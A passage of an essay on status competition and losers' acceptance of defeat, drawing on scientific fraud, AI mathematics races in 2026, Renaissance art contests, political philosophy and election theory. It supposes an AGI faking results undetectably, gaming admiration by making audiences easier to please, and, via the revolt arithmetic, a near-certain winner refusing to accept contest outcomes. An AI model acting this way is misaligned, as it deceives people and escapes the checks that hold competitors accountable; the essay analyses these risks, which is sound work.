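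Schön worked at Bell Labs in New Jersey, where he reported spectacular results, including a transistor made from a single layer of organic molecules. In 2001 he was publishing roughly one paper every eight days. Researchers at other laboratories tried to reproduce his experiments and failed, but they could not be sure the fault was his, since they might have lacked his skill or materials.

In 2002 Lydia Sohn, then at Princeton, noticed that graphs from two of Schön's experiments, done at very different temperatures, had identical noise. Noise is the random jitter in a measurement, so it should never repeat. Schön said he had sent in the wrong graph by mistake. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper. Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford, which learned that Schön had kept no proper notebooks and deleted most of his raw data. The committee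 found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and Bell Labs fired him.

Other physicists caught Schön by reading his papers closely. Failed replications probably helped by making people suspicious. His results were also important enough for rivals to want to build on them, and a fraud with unremarkable results in a less active field might have lasted much longer.

Replication can check a competitor's results only if somebody else has the equipment, the skill and a reason to try. The threat to reputation works only on a competitor who expects a long career under one name and cares about it. A company might retire a disgraced AI model and release another, and the old model's record might not count against the new one.

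Cheats are caught only if they make a mistake that checkers can recognise. Schön made a crude one. A few lines of code would have given each graph its own noise, and an AGI would be unlikely to leave them out. Scientists would need either better checks or an AGI that did not want to cheat, such as one that took pride in finding and sharing the truth.

### A much faster competitor

In 2026, AI systems began solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often faster than mathematicians could read the solutions. The companies and people involved had ambitions, but nobody has shown that any of the systems wanted status for itself. The episode is therefore evidence about how a very fast competitor affects a contest, not about how an AI with a status drive would behave.

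The worst dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked privately on related equations for about a year with the help of several AI models. In The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Buckmaster says they had their key results by 15 August and a machine-checked proof a week later. They then began turning the machine's arguments into readable papers.

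OpenAI says it started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The company had about 10,000 AI agents work together, and after 88 hours they had proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September and said it would not claim the prize money.

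Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress and adopted the same method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied it: "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Both sides built on an approach that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed.

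Even on OpenAI's account, a rumour was enough to start the race. When a hard problem took years, hearing that a rival had made progress rarely let anyone overtake them. A competitor that needs only 88 hours can wait for a sign that a problem is solvable and still finish first. Buckmaster and Alpöge were vulnerable to being overtaken because they had stopped to make their work readable. Hill and Stein would expect racing to discourage that kind of care.

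### A check that trusts nobody

Correctness suffered much less than Hill and Stein's results might suggest, because many of the new proofs were in a form that a computer can check. The programming language Lean breaks a proof into tiny steps and verifies each one, so the check does not depend on whether the prover is honest, famous or much cleverer than the reader.

This check was becoming much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof eventually filled more than 500 pages and was not fully checked by machine until November 2026. The start-up Axiom Math also used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a vast result that no single person had fully understood. It found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

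When Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that month, dozens of people ran the 17-million-line proof on their own computers. Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that volunteers certified it within a day. Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

A computer can certify a proof, but people must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October came with formal proofs. Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean. For example, no program can confirm from a paper alone that a chemist ran the experiment it describes.

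### Who gets the credit

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who deserves the admiration for it. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, an old question about points in the plane, listed only the company as its author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, recounts that Bubeck objected when another post singled out the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, saying that the result was an achievement of the whole company. *Authorship in the AI Age* also notes that most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. The Association for Computing Machinery requires every author to be "an identifiable human being", according to *Quick clarification on authorship*.

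The share of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before journal review) that acknowledged some use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026). Mathematicians had not agreed on how to share the credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves it for humans, but Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

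The argument matters because the priority rule works only if there is someone to reward and someone to blame. Schön, for example, lost his job when his results turned out to be false. When a company signs a paper that is wrong or fails to credit earlier work, no particular person's reputation has to suffer. If a model signs the paper instead, the penalty works only if the model cares about its reputation.

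The companies could also use mathematical prestige to raise money. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quotes Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, as saying that the main laboratories were using mathematics "to attract investment" in a "competition to the death". If he is right, the companies had far more at stake than credit from mathematicians.

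### Whether the contest still did its job

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of insight because people could hardly do it without finding new ideas, which others would spend years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that companies rushing out solutions will leave no time for this, and will neglect to cite the people whose work they used.

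This resembles specification gaming, in which a competitor meets the literal measure of success without serving the measure's purpose, although nobody needed to cheat. OpenAI's agents solved the problem, and the solution was public. The measure had worked partly because all the competitors were human.

Others see less of a problem. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, and that some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's work, but he does not think this is necessarily a flaw. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever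 makes the discoveries. He sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

If the purpose of the contest was to produce true results that anyone could use, it produced them at an extraordinary rate in 2026, but it did less well at producing explanations. In October Tao announced a public project for mathematicians to repair unclear proofs and missing citations in OpenAI's write-ups. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, lists the project among the responses to AI. Rushed protein structures similarly left later researchers to improve the winner's work. It is too soon to know whether mathematicians will catch up, or whether fewer students will learn to do research if machines keep solving the problems they would have trained on.

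Mathematicians have started to change the contest, though not always independently of the competitors. Torres notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to fund a $15 million Simons Foundation programme that will, among other things, develop standards for evaluating AI in mathematics. Because the companies are contributing while the standards are still under discussion, they have a chance to influence the rules even if they never ask for a favour.

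## Art: many contests with different judges

A sculpture's success depends on what the judges admire, because nobody can check it the way a computer can check a proof. Judges differ, so an artist who loses in front of one jury can look for another, or take up a different art. Filippo Brunelleschi, for example, lost a competition to make bronze doors for the Baptistery in Florence, and later built the dome of the cathedral opposite.

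### The Baptistery doors

The Calimala, a rich guild of cloth merchants, looked after the Baptistery. In the winter of 1400–1401 it decided to hold a competition for a second pair of doors. Each entrant had a year to make one bronze panel of Abraham about to sacrifice his son Isaac. Finestre sull'Arte's *The 1401 competition that changed art history* names seven competitors. Lorenzo Ghiberti, then in his early twenties, won.

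Minton (1977), in *Perspectives on the Competition of 1400-2*, separates the few surviving documents from later stories about the competition. A fire destroyed nearly all the guild's records in the eighteenth century, but a Florentine senator had already copied or summarised some of them. His notes show that the guild wanted to choose the best of several masters, gave the doors to Ghiberti in 1402, and planned to gild one of the trial panels, presumably his. Ghiberti signed a contract in November 1403 to make three panels a year for 200 florins.

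Ghiberti's and Brunelleschi's panels both survive. Ghiberti cast his in one piece, and it weighs 18.5 kg to Brunelleschi's 25.5 kg. The doors needed 28 panels, so they would have taken nearly 200 kg more bronze at Brunelleschi's weight than at Ghiberti's. Lee (2025), in *Florence's Missing Bronzes*, doubts the traditional accounts and suggests that Ghiberti's simpler design may have suited the project better.

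Most of the rest comes from partisans who wrote decades later. Ghiberti claimed in his memoirs that all 34 judges, and even his rivals, agreed he had won. Brunelleschi's biographer, probably Antonio Manetti, wrote around 1480 that the judges could not decide and offered the work to both men, but that Brunelleschi refused to share it. SUNY Oneonta's *Baptistry Competition* prints the two versions side by side.

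The idea that Brunelleschi set out to be first in some other art appeared later still. Giorgio Vasari, who published his lives of the artists in 1550, gave him a noble speech in which he says this and urges the guild to choose Ghiberti. Vasari also added the sculptor Donatello to the competitors, and Minton thinks he probably made that detail up. In a version by Vasari's contemporary Giovanni Battista Gelli, Brunelleschi goes home and smashes his models.

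Brunelleschi lost one contest and succeeded in another, but there is no good evidence that losing made him change careers, or that the change ended his rivalry with Ghiberti. The cathedral belonged to a different guild, the Lana, so he had new judges. But when work on the dome began in 1420, the cathedral's officials appointed Ghiberti to supervise it alongside him. People also remember Brunelleschi because he succeeded, whereas few today could name anything made by Simone da Colle, who lost the same competition.

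### Nozick: more ways to do well

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a general reason to expect a second contest to help. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he starts from the premise that people judge how good they are at something by comparing themselves with others. He imagines a man in an isolated village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until a professional player arrives.

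Nozick also assumes that people care about several abilities, or dimensions, and give some more weight than others. In the simplest case, a person's opinion of himself is the weighted total of his scores, so more people can think well of themselves if they weight the dimensions differently from one another.

Suppose Marta scores 9 out of 10 for painting and 5 for singing, while Piero scores 6 and 8.

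| Weight on painting | Weight on singing | Marta's total | Piero's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 80% | 5.8 | 7.6 |

If everyone in town cares mostly about painting, even Piero ranks himself second, but if he and his friends care mostly about singing, he and Marta can both believe they are ahead. Nozick therefore thought a society could best avoid wide differences in self-esteem by having "no common weighting of dimensions". Piero's friends matter in this example because Nozick wanted people to find dimensions that some others also considered important.

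Nozick tested this on someone who scores lowest on every dimension that anybody values. One could tell this person that he has made unusually good use of limited abilities, but that only gives him another comparison to win, and there is nothing else for him in Nozick's argument.

Extra dimensions might even make some people worse off. Nozick allowed that some feel like failures if they do badly at any one important thing. Econlib's *Envy*, a book chapter that discusses his argument, supposes that people resent lacking any particular advantage as bitterly as they resent lacking money. If so, Piero's singing would not console him for his weaker painting. Nozick offered his model as a framework for discussion rather than as psychology, so we can't use it to estimate how many people are like this.

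### Rawls: not looking at other people's ladders

Piero might also be happier if he seldom met any painters. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, makes this kind of argument about envy between richer and poorer people. He assumes that three conditions encourage envy to turn hostile:

- People doubt their own worth and their ability to do anything worthwhile.
- Everyday life often reminds them, painfully, that others are better off.
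- They see no constructive alternative to making the better-off lose something.

Rawls also assumes that people mostly compare themselves with members of their own group or a similar one. A society with many clubs, churches and professions therefore contains many "noncomparing groups", whose members have fewer painful reminders of what others have. When members of different groups meet, they do so as citizens with equal rights, so everyone has some standing that does not depend on winning.

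The Florentine guilds are a hard test for this argument. The Calimala and the Lana had separate members and businesses, but the Baptistery faced the cathedral, and the Lana was decorating the cathedral's front at the time. Historians often mention rivalry with the Lana as a reason for the competition for the Baptistery doors, according to SUNY Oneonta. Separate groups evidently do compare themselves when they can see each other's work. The comparison did little harm here because the Calimala could respond constructively by ordering magnificent doors. Rawls calls this emulative envy.

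His argument is less help to someone who has just lost to a rival he knows. Rawls distinguishes general envy, which people feel toward those who are better off, from particular envy, which they feel toward a competitor who won what they wanted. He thinks particular envy is to some extent "endemic to human life" and expects it to be stronger after a heavier defeat. For example, belonging to a different club would not have helped Brunelleschi much once his rival Ghiberti was working on the same dome.

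### Walzer: keeping the ladders apart

Having many contests also helps little if the winner of one can buy first place in the others. Michael Walzer wrote *Spheres of Justice* (1983) partly to prevent this. His first premise is that each good's meaning in a given society determines how people should distribute it. In The New York Review of Books, Ronald Dworkin gives examples of this premise: medicine should go to those who need it, honours to those who deserve them, and higher education to the talented.

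Walzer's second premise is that a person may fairly hold a great deal of one good but must not use it to get an unrelated one. He calls the result complex equality. Under his formal definition, quoted in the reader's notes *Spheres of Justice #3* (2019), a citizen's standing in one sphere can't be undercut by his standing in another. Being poor, for example, should not keep him from getting medical care. Walzer expected different people to do well in different spheres, so that many small inequalities would not add up to a large one. *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll, 2019) explains that Walzer accepted unequal holdings but wanted a society without domination.

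Alcibiades clearly broke Walzer's rule when he offered his racing victories as a reason to give him an army. Ghiberti's share in the dome is a harder case. He was an admired sculptor by 1420, but he had also submitted a model for the dome. The officials respected the boundary between the two arts only if they appointed him for the model rather than for his fame, and they may not have known which it was. Admiration is hard to confine to one field because success in one is often some evidence of ability in another.

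Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, objects that the same people could win in every sphere without breaking any boundary between spheres. The qualities that bring success at school may also bring money, authority and an attractive partner. Walzer had considered this possibility and answered that it would suggest a society of equals was not a realistic hope. Arneson thinks Walzer concedes the argument with this answer, since it means that separate spheres produce equality only if talents happen to be spread across different people.

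Walzer's rule also depends on what a society already believes. Replying to Dworkin in The New York Review of Books, Walzer called his own argument for public medical care "historical, sociological, contingent". People have formed views over centuries about what a rich person may fairly buy, but they have hardly begun to form views about what an AGI may do with the admiration it earns. The rule therefore gives AGI designers little guidance for now.

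### Some ladders rank above others

People rank contests as well as competitors, which works against the hope, shared by Nozick, Rawls and Walzer, that they won't combine everything into a single ranking. The retellings of the Baptistery competition offer a small example. Ghiberti counted workers in gold and silver among his judges. About a century later, Gelli listed only painters and sculptors, along with four officials. Minton sees this as a sign that Florentines had begun to separate the fine arts from mere crafts. A disappointed painter of Gelli's time could still become a goldsmith, but he would have been moving to a less prestigious field.

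Announcing that all contests are equal would not easily fix this. Nozick warned that a central campaign to make some dimension of comparison matter less would tend to create a new one, with people competing over how much they had contributed to the campaign. If an AI company gave its system a list of approved contests, the system would presumably notice which ones people really cared about.

### An entrant that wins everything

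Suppose a newcomer called Ursula scores 10 for painting and 10 for singing. Her total is 10 whatever the weights, so no weighting puts Marta or Piero ahead of her. A capable AGI could be in Ursula's position in thousands of contests at once, since it could run many copies of itself. Nozick described a similar case, in which a mathematician who proves the occasional theorem meets a group of people who settle his conjectures almost as soon as he thinks of them. Some mathematicians had much the same experience with AI in 2026.

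People may still have a refuge if they don't count the AGI as a rival. Nozick assumed that people compare themselves with "other similar beings", and a runner does not feel humiliated by a motorcycle. Millions of people still follow human chess, although computers have long been stronger than any human. Contests reserved for humans could therefore survive, and they would work best where the audience cares who is competing. Someone who just wants a good novel may not mind who wrote it.

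An AGI with a status drive might not accept being excluded from contests reserved for humans, because those could be the ones people admired most. Having many contests also does little to separate AGIs that are copies of one model. They have the same strengths, so none has its own contest to fall back on.

### Status for charm

The proposal needs plenty of admired contests in which winning does no harm. An idea from the economist Robin Hanson suggests that rich countries will have them. In *Dreamtime Social Games*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that societies under threat give status for abilities that help them survive, such as hunting in a famine and fighting in a war. As people come to feel safe, they give more status for beauty, wit, artistic taste and popularity. He mentions Versailles, the Japanese court in *The Tale of Genji*, and Google.

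Hanson supports this with a few well-chosen examples. He does not measure how safe societies felt or whom they honoured, and someone else could pick other examples. Sipes's finding that warlike societies usually have combative sports fits the first half of the idea. The Baptistery competition fits the idea less well, because the Calimala began it while Milanese troops were threatening Florence. The guild may have hoped that splendid doors would raise morale, which would make sculpture useful in a war. But if we can call sculpture useful whenever that suits the theory, almost no case could count against the theory. A proper test would compare whom many societies honoured before and after a threat.

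If Hanson is right, an AGI could find plenty of harmless ways to be admired, but people might admire it more for its charm than for useful work. He complains that people already choose doctors and lawyers by prestige and seldom ask for their track records.

### Winning over the judges

An artist can win partly by persuading the audience, because the audience's taste is the standard, whereas a footballer cannot score by persuading the crowd that the ball crossed the line. According to Manetti, Ghiberti spent much of his year asking advice from the goldsmiths, painters and sculptors who were likely to judge the competition, and he remade his wax model as often as the best of them thought necessary. By the time they judged the panels, they had already praised his widely and found it awkward to change their minds.

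Even Manetti, who was no friend of Ghiberti's, did not accuse him of breaking a rule. Vasari told the same story as an example of sensible openness to criticism. Both could be right, since the advice may have improved the panel and also made the jury friendlier. Ghiberti's Isaac resembles an ancient statue, which is unusual in his work. The art historian Giancarlo Gentilini, quoted in Finestre sull'Arte, thinks a colleague may have suggested it. Ghiberti had apparently sensed that some judges would like a reference to antiquity.

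Organisers can deal with some of this by choosing judges who have never met the entrants and by hiding the artists' names. They can do much less about an artist who changes taste in general. Art historians now tend to regard Brunelleschi's panel as more revolutionary than Ghiberti's, and some textbooks begin the Renaissance with it. Writers on both sides tried to influence later opinion. Ghiberti made his case in his memoirs, which may be the first autobiography by an artist, according to the National Gallery, and Manetti made Brunelleschi's case in a biography. Minton found that historians were still taking sides in the twentieth century, usually with the man they were writing about.

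Good artists often teach their audiences to like something new. The audiences are glad of it, and most people would not call it cheating. But when applause grows, it is hard to tell whether the work has got better or the audience has changed. Companies already have a version of this problem with language models optimised to please people. An AGI that wanted admiration could raise its score by making better art or by making people easier to please, and Approval Reward might reinforce both.

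A very persuasive AGI could also undo the advantage of having many judges. Brunelleschi could look for work from the Lana because the Calimala did not determine the Lana's taste. If one artist taught every jury to want the same things, a loser could keep losing for the same reasons, however many contests he entered.

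## Elections: why losers accept defeat

A sculptor who loses one competition can enter another, but a country has only one government at a time. Whoever wins a national election gains control of the army, the police and the tax office, and can often change the rules of the next election. Power over other people is the prize in an election, whereas in sport or art it is a side effect of winning that organisers may try to limit.

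Defeated governments now often hand power to people they despise, but for most of modern history this was rare. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, looked at about 3,000 elections since 1788. In 68 countries, including China and Russia, no election had led to a peaceful transfer of power between parties by 2008.

### Waiting for another turn

Adam Przeworski, a political scientist at New York University, is known for the remark that "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections". Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains the remark for general readers. In Przeworski's account, losers can have reason to accept defeat even if they don't admire democracy.

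The 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* describes an imaginary country that tosses a coin to choose its government. If the coin lands heads, the government stays, and if tails, the opposition takes over. Both parties might obey the coin even though it can't express the will of the people or reward good government. Losers who expect another toss in a few years may choose to wait rather than fight a civil war, and winners may risk losing office at the next toss rather than provoke one.

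A simple condition describes the loser's choice. The loser stays in the contest if

d·q·W ≥ p·W − c

Here W is the value of office, q is the chance of winning next time, and d is a discount for waiting. The chance that a revolt would succeed is p, and c is the harm the loser would suffer by revolting.

Suppose office is worth 100 to a defeated party. The party has a 50% chance of winning the next election, and it values a future win at 90% of a win today. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45. A revolt has a 40% chance of success and does the party 20 worth of harm whether or not it succeeds, so it is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20, or 20. The party accepts defeat because waiting is worth more than revolting.

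| What changes | Value of waiting | Value of revolt | The loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 20 | complies |
| Chance of winning next time falls to 20% | 18 | 20 | revolts |
| Discount falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | 15 | 20 | revolts |
| Chance of a successful revolt rises to 70% | 45 | 50 | revolts |
| Revolt costs nothing | 45 | 40 | complies |
| Office is worth 200 | 90 | 60 | complies |
| Office is worth 200 and a revolt has a 60% chance | 90 | 100 | revolts |

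In this example, the party would still comply if revolt did it no harm or if the value of office doubled, because waiting gives it better odds than fighting. A bigger prize can lead to revolt when force offers the better odds, since the expected gain from fighting grows with the prize while the expected harm stays the same. With a 60% chance of a successful revolt, the party would comply if office were worth 100 but not if it were worth 200. By the same arithmetic, a competitor that was almost sure to win a fight, and would suffer little harm in it, would have little reason to wait.

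The condition is simplified in that it counts only one future election, treats a party as a single person, and assumes that everyone knows the odds and that the winner will hold another election. It also leaves out what happens to the losers in the meantime. Przeworski once told a Polish communist reformer that his party would lose a competitive election, and the man replied that the important question was "what we would lose". If the new government were likely to imprison its predecessors, and this reduced the value of waiting by 30, the party in the example would be left with 15 and would do better to revolt.

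Real countries count votes instead of tossing coins, and Przeworski thinks the count helps to keep the peace because it shows roughly who would win a fight. If people are about equally strong and well armed, the side with more votes would probably also have the stronger army. He concedes that the count no longer shows this once war depends on professional soldiers and advanced weapons. Even then, each side can learn from the result how many people might resist it, and over what.

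### Telling everyone at once

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, objects that Przeworski's argument doesn't explain why anyone would bother with elections. In Fearon's version of the model, two parties will both accept elections only if each one's chance of winning at the polls is close enough to its chance of winning a fight. Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of the value of power, and a party of the rich would win a fight 70% of the time. The rich then need at least a 56% chance of winning elections (0.8 × 0.7), and the poor need at least 24% (0.8 × 0.3), so both sides will accept elections only while the rich party's chance of winning stays between 56% and 76%. A weighted coin could keep the odds in that range permanently, but in elections the odds can move outside it as voters change their minds. If elections were only a way of taking turns, Fearon writes, they would be "bizarrely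 elaborate and ineffectual".

Fearon thinks elections solve a problem for citizens who want to restrain a ruler. Suppose a ruler will fall if 10,000 people march on the palace. Each citizen knows that the government has let her own street decay, but she can't tell how many others have been treated as badly. Marching is risky, and a march of 200 people would achieve nothing, so she stays at home unless she expects a crowd. Everyone else reasons the same way. In Fearon's model, where small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can keep everything and give the citizens nothing.

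An election date gives citizens a shared signal. If the ruler cancels the vote or rigs it blatantly, everyone finds out at the same time and knows that everyone else has too. The vote count also combines what each person knows about how the government has treated them. A ruler who loses and tries to stay can therefore expect a large protest. If he believes it would succeed, he leaves and no protest is needed.

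The threat of protest is less effective against subtle cheating. A ruler might ban one candidate, buy a television station and add a few votes in remote districts without doing anything flagrant enough to provoke mass protests. Fearon's example is Vladimir Putin's gradual undermining of democracy in Russia.

Election observers can help by giving everyone the same information. Fearon cites Susan Hyde's research on Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where observers visited polling stations more or less at random. She found that the incumbent received almost 6% less on average in the first round at the stations they visited. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* reports that protests are more likely and last longer after international observers criticise an election. That fits Fearon's account, although a badly rigged election might lead to protests even without the observers' criticism.

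Fearon's mechanism is more encouraging for the proposal than Przeworski's because it lets many weak people restrain one strong competitor. But they must be able to see the cheating and be strong enough together to stop it.

### When losers have complied

Wealth is one of the best predictors of whether a democracy survives. In 1999 Przeworski reported that a democracy with an income per person below $1,000, in 1985 dollars adjusted for prices, had an expected life of about eight years, compared with 18 years for one between $1,001 and $2,000. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when its income per person was $6,055. *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (2021) adds one exception, Thailand in 2014, which was only slightly richer. Perhaps people in rich countries have more to lose from a civil war, which would raise c in the condition, but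 the figures don't show why wealth matters.

Practice at handing over power seems to matter too. Przeworski divided each country's history into runs of elections without a coup, civil war or other constitutional breakdown. Of 423 such runs, 51% broke down before power had changed hands between parties. After one change of party the figure was 18%, and after three it was 7%. None of the 18 runs with more than six changes broke down. The first change took nine elections on average, the second only 3.4 more and the third 2.3 more.

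Przeworski thinks parties learn from each change of government that they can lose office and survive. A party that has seen its rivals step down has better reason to expect another turn in office. But some of the pattern must have a more ordinary explanation, because countries that were stable for other reasons would also have lasted long enough to change governments many times. Eighteen is also a small number.

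The stakes of an election are harder to measure. Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015), in *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, used a mathematical model and found that parties respect results when the gap between winning and losing is neither too small nor too large. Losers will fight if the gap is very large, but if it is tiny, a loser can claim victory because the winner won't think office is worth a fight. Consistent with this, some of Przeworski's earlier work found that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which leaves the others with little influence and perhaps little hope.

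Hungary's election in April 2026 fits much of this. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister for 16 years, and many people worried that he would not accept defeat. According to Michigan Public's *Hungary's Viktor Orbán concedes defeat, ending 16 years in power* (2026), he congratulated his challenger, Péter Magyar, surprisingly early on election night. Orbán knew from experience that losers can return. He had last lost in 2006, according to Sasipornkarn and Janjevic's *Hungary election* (2026), and was back in office by 2010. Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026) reported that his party chose him as its leader again in June and that he announced he would never give up.

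The next transfer of power may be harder. Magyar's party won 141 of the 199 seats, or 71%. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's account of the new government's first 100 days, describes corruption investigations, a new agency to recover assets, and changes to the Constitutional Court and the judiciary. Hungarians may have good reasons to want all of these measures. But they also make defeat worse for Orbán's side, which may make a future government with something to hide less willing to accept losing.

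Botswana had much less practice at handing over power, since the Botswana Democratic Party had dominated the country for 58 years, from independence until its defeat in October 2024. Carnegie Endowment's *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy* (2025) lists Botswana's government among several in Africa that conceded that year and oversaw a smooth handover. The article also describes the work of Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who catalogued how losing presidential candidates around the world reacted, and reports that clear concessions rose to more than 60% of elections between 2020 and 2024.

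International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024) found that a losing candidate or party publicly rejected the outcome of one in five elections between mid-2020 and mid-2024. Some of these losers were probably right to object, because conceding a rigged election helps the people who rigged it.

### The United States in 1801 and 2021

The first transfer of power between parties after an election took place in the United States in 1801, and it nearly failed. President John Adams, a Federalist, had lost to Thomas Jefferson's Republicans. But Jefferson had tied with his running mate, Aaron Burr, because electors then did not cast separate votes for president and vice-president. The outgoing House of Representatives had to break the tie, and the Federalists there had enough votes to block a decision.

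In 1801, Federalists in the House of Representatives backed Aaron Burr for president and blocked Thomas Jefferson's election for 35 ballots. Some of them talked of putting someone else in charge. Jefferson wrote to James Monroe, the governor of Virginia, that his side had threatened an armed response if they tried. On the 36th ballot James Bayard, a Federalist and Delaware's only congressman, stopped supporting Burr, and Jefferson won.

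Bayard had to consider what his party would lose as well as the threat of force. He later testified that he had received assurances, through an intermediary, that Jefferson would keep the navy, honour the public debt and leave minor officials in their jobs. Jefferson denied making any bargain. The Federalists also kept a share of power, since Adams had just appointed John Marshall chief justice, and Marshall served for 34 years. Losers comply because of the chances they think they have. The Federalists gave up the presidency expecting to compete for it again, and they did, but they never won it back.

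In 2020 Donald Trump lost the presidential election to Joe Biden by about seven million votes. He refused to concede, and he and his allies filed many lawsuits, nearly all of which failed. He pressed officials in Georgia to find him more votes and urged his vice-president, Mike Pence, to reject some states' results. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of his supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. Congress finished the count that night, and Biden took office two weeks later under heavy military guard.

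By Przeworski's measures, the United States was the country least likely to have trouble over an election. It was rich, and since 1800 an incumbent party had lost the presidency and peacefully left office 22 times. His statistical model put the chance of a constitutional breakdown in 2020 at around one in a billion. No breakdown happened, but Przeworski still treats Donald Trump's refusal to accept defeat as an anomaly, because nothing like it had occurred in such a well-established democracy. He suspects that political polarisation, which the model leaves out, had raised the stakes. In 2016, 41% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans saw the other party as a threat to the nation. Przeworski has since become more doubtful about his methods. In a diary quoted in *Adam Przeworski*, he writes that neither his analysis nor his statistics equip him to understand events that change by the hour.

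The simple condition also poorly predicts Trump's response to the 2020 election. His chance of staying in office looked small, and he was free to run again, so under the condition he should have conceded. He may have misjudged his chances or believed that he had really won. But he could also deny the result and still leave on the appointed day, an option the condition omits. Doing so turned out to do him little political harm. The Senate acquitted him in February 2021, and voters returned him to the presidency in 2024.

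Among defeated candidates for Congress in 2020 and 2022, 14% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats explicitly refused to concede, according to Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress*. Such refusals can spread, according to Good Authority, because when one party tries to overturn an election, its opponents may conclude that it will rig the next one if it gets the chance. In Good Authority's worked example, the opponents would revolt too if their chance of winning fell from 50% to 20%.

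### Fair rules or good odds

In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, Przeworski considers self-interest enough to explain why losers accept defeat, whereas many people would credit a belief that the rules are fair. He wrote in 1999 that he knew of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people comply with the result. Fearon leaves more room for principle. In his account, the crowd that threatens the ruler may care about democracy or may just fear becoming poorer, and the threat works either way.

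If losers accepted defeat only because the election was fair, it should not matter much who won. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026) tested this in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, a study of losers' consent, the willingness of the defeated side to accept a result. They showed each of 5,370 German adults five invented election results, listing the parties' seats, the governing coalition and the chancellor's party. Participants rated how acceptable each result was from 0 to 10. Those who rated a result below 5 also said how likely they were to join a protest against it.

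The Germans rated 55% of the results below the midpoint and leaned towards protesting against 23% of them. Acceptance depended most on how well their favourite party and their most disliked party had done, and the disliked party mattered more. Average acceptance fell from 5.5 to 2.5 among Green supporters when the far-right AfD was in government, but only from 5.0 to 4.4 among AfD supporters when the Greens were. The number of parties in the coalition and whether the chancellor came from the largest party made little or no difference.

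This finding counts somewhat against the idea that people accept whatever a fair procedure produces. But it is not strong evidence that losers calculate whether to accept defeat, since people can dislike a party without working out the odds of a revolt. Some Green supporters may have thought the AfD would endanger democracy itself. Peaceful protest is also within the rules, and people risk nothing by answering a survey.

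Anger about losing does not necessarily weaken people's commitment to the rules. *Angry losers* reminded American partisans of an electoral loss and found no evidence of the expected effect on their support for political violence or democratic norms, although a brief reminder is much milder than an actual defeat. Real losses seem to affect some voters more than others. *Losers’ dissent* (Schäfer and Wenker, 2025) argues that losing lowers satisfaction with democracy most among populist voters, who take the result as a sign of whether the system works.

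Politicians' behaviour is also hard to interpret. CDDRL's *Presidential Election Concessions* reports Meng's finding that, across 638 presidential elections in 107 countries, losing incumbents conceded more often than losing challengers. This could be a sign of principle, because incumbents control the army and the police, so a calculating incumbent should have the best chance of a successful revolt and be the least willing to concede. But the most ruthless incumbents may rig elections so that they never lose, and challengers may refuse to concede because they have been cheated.

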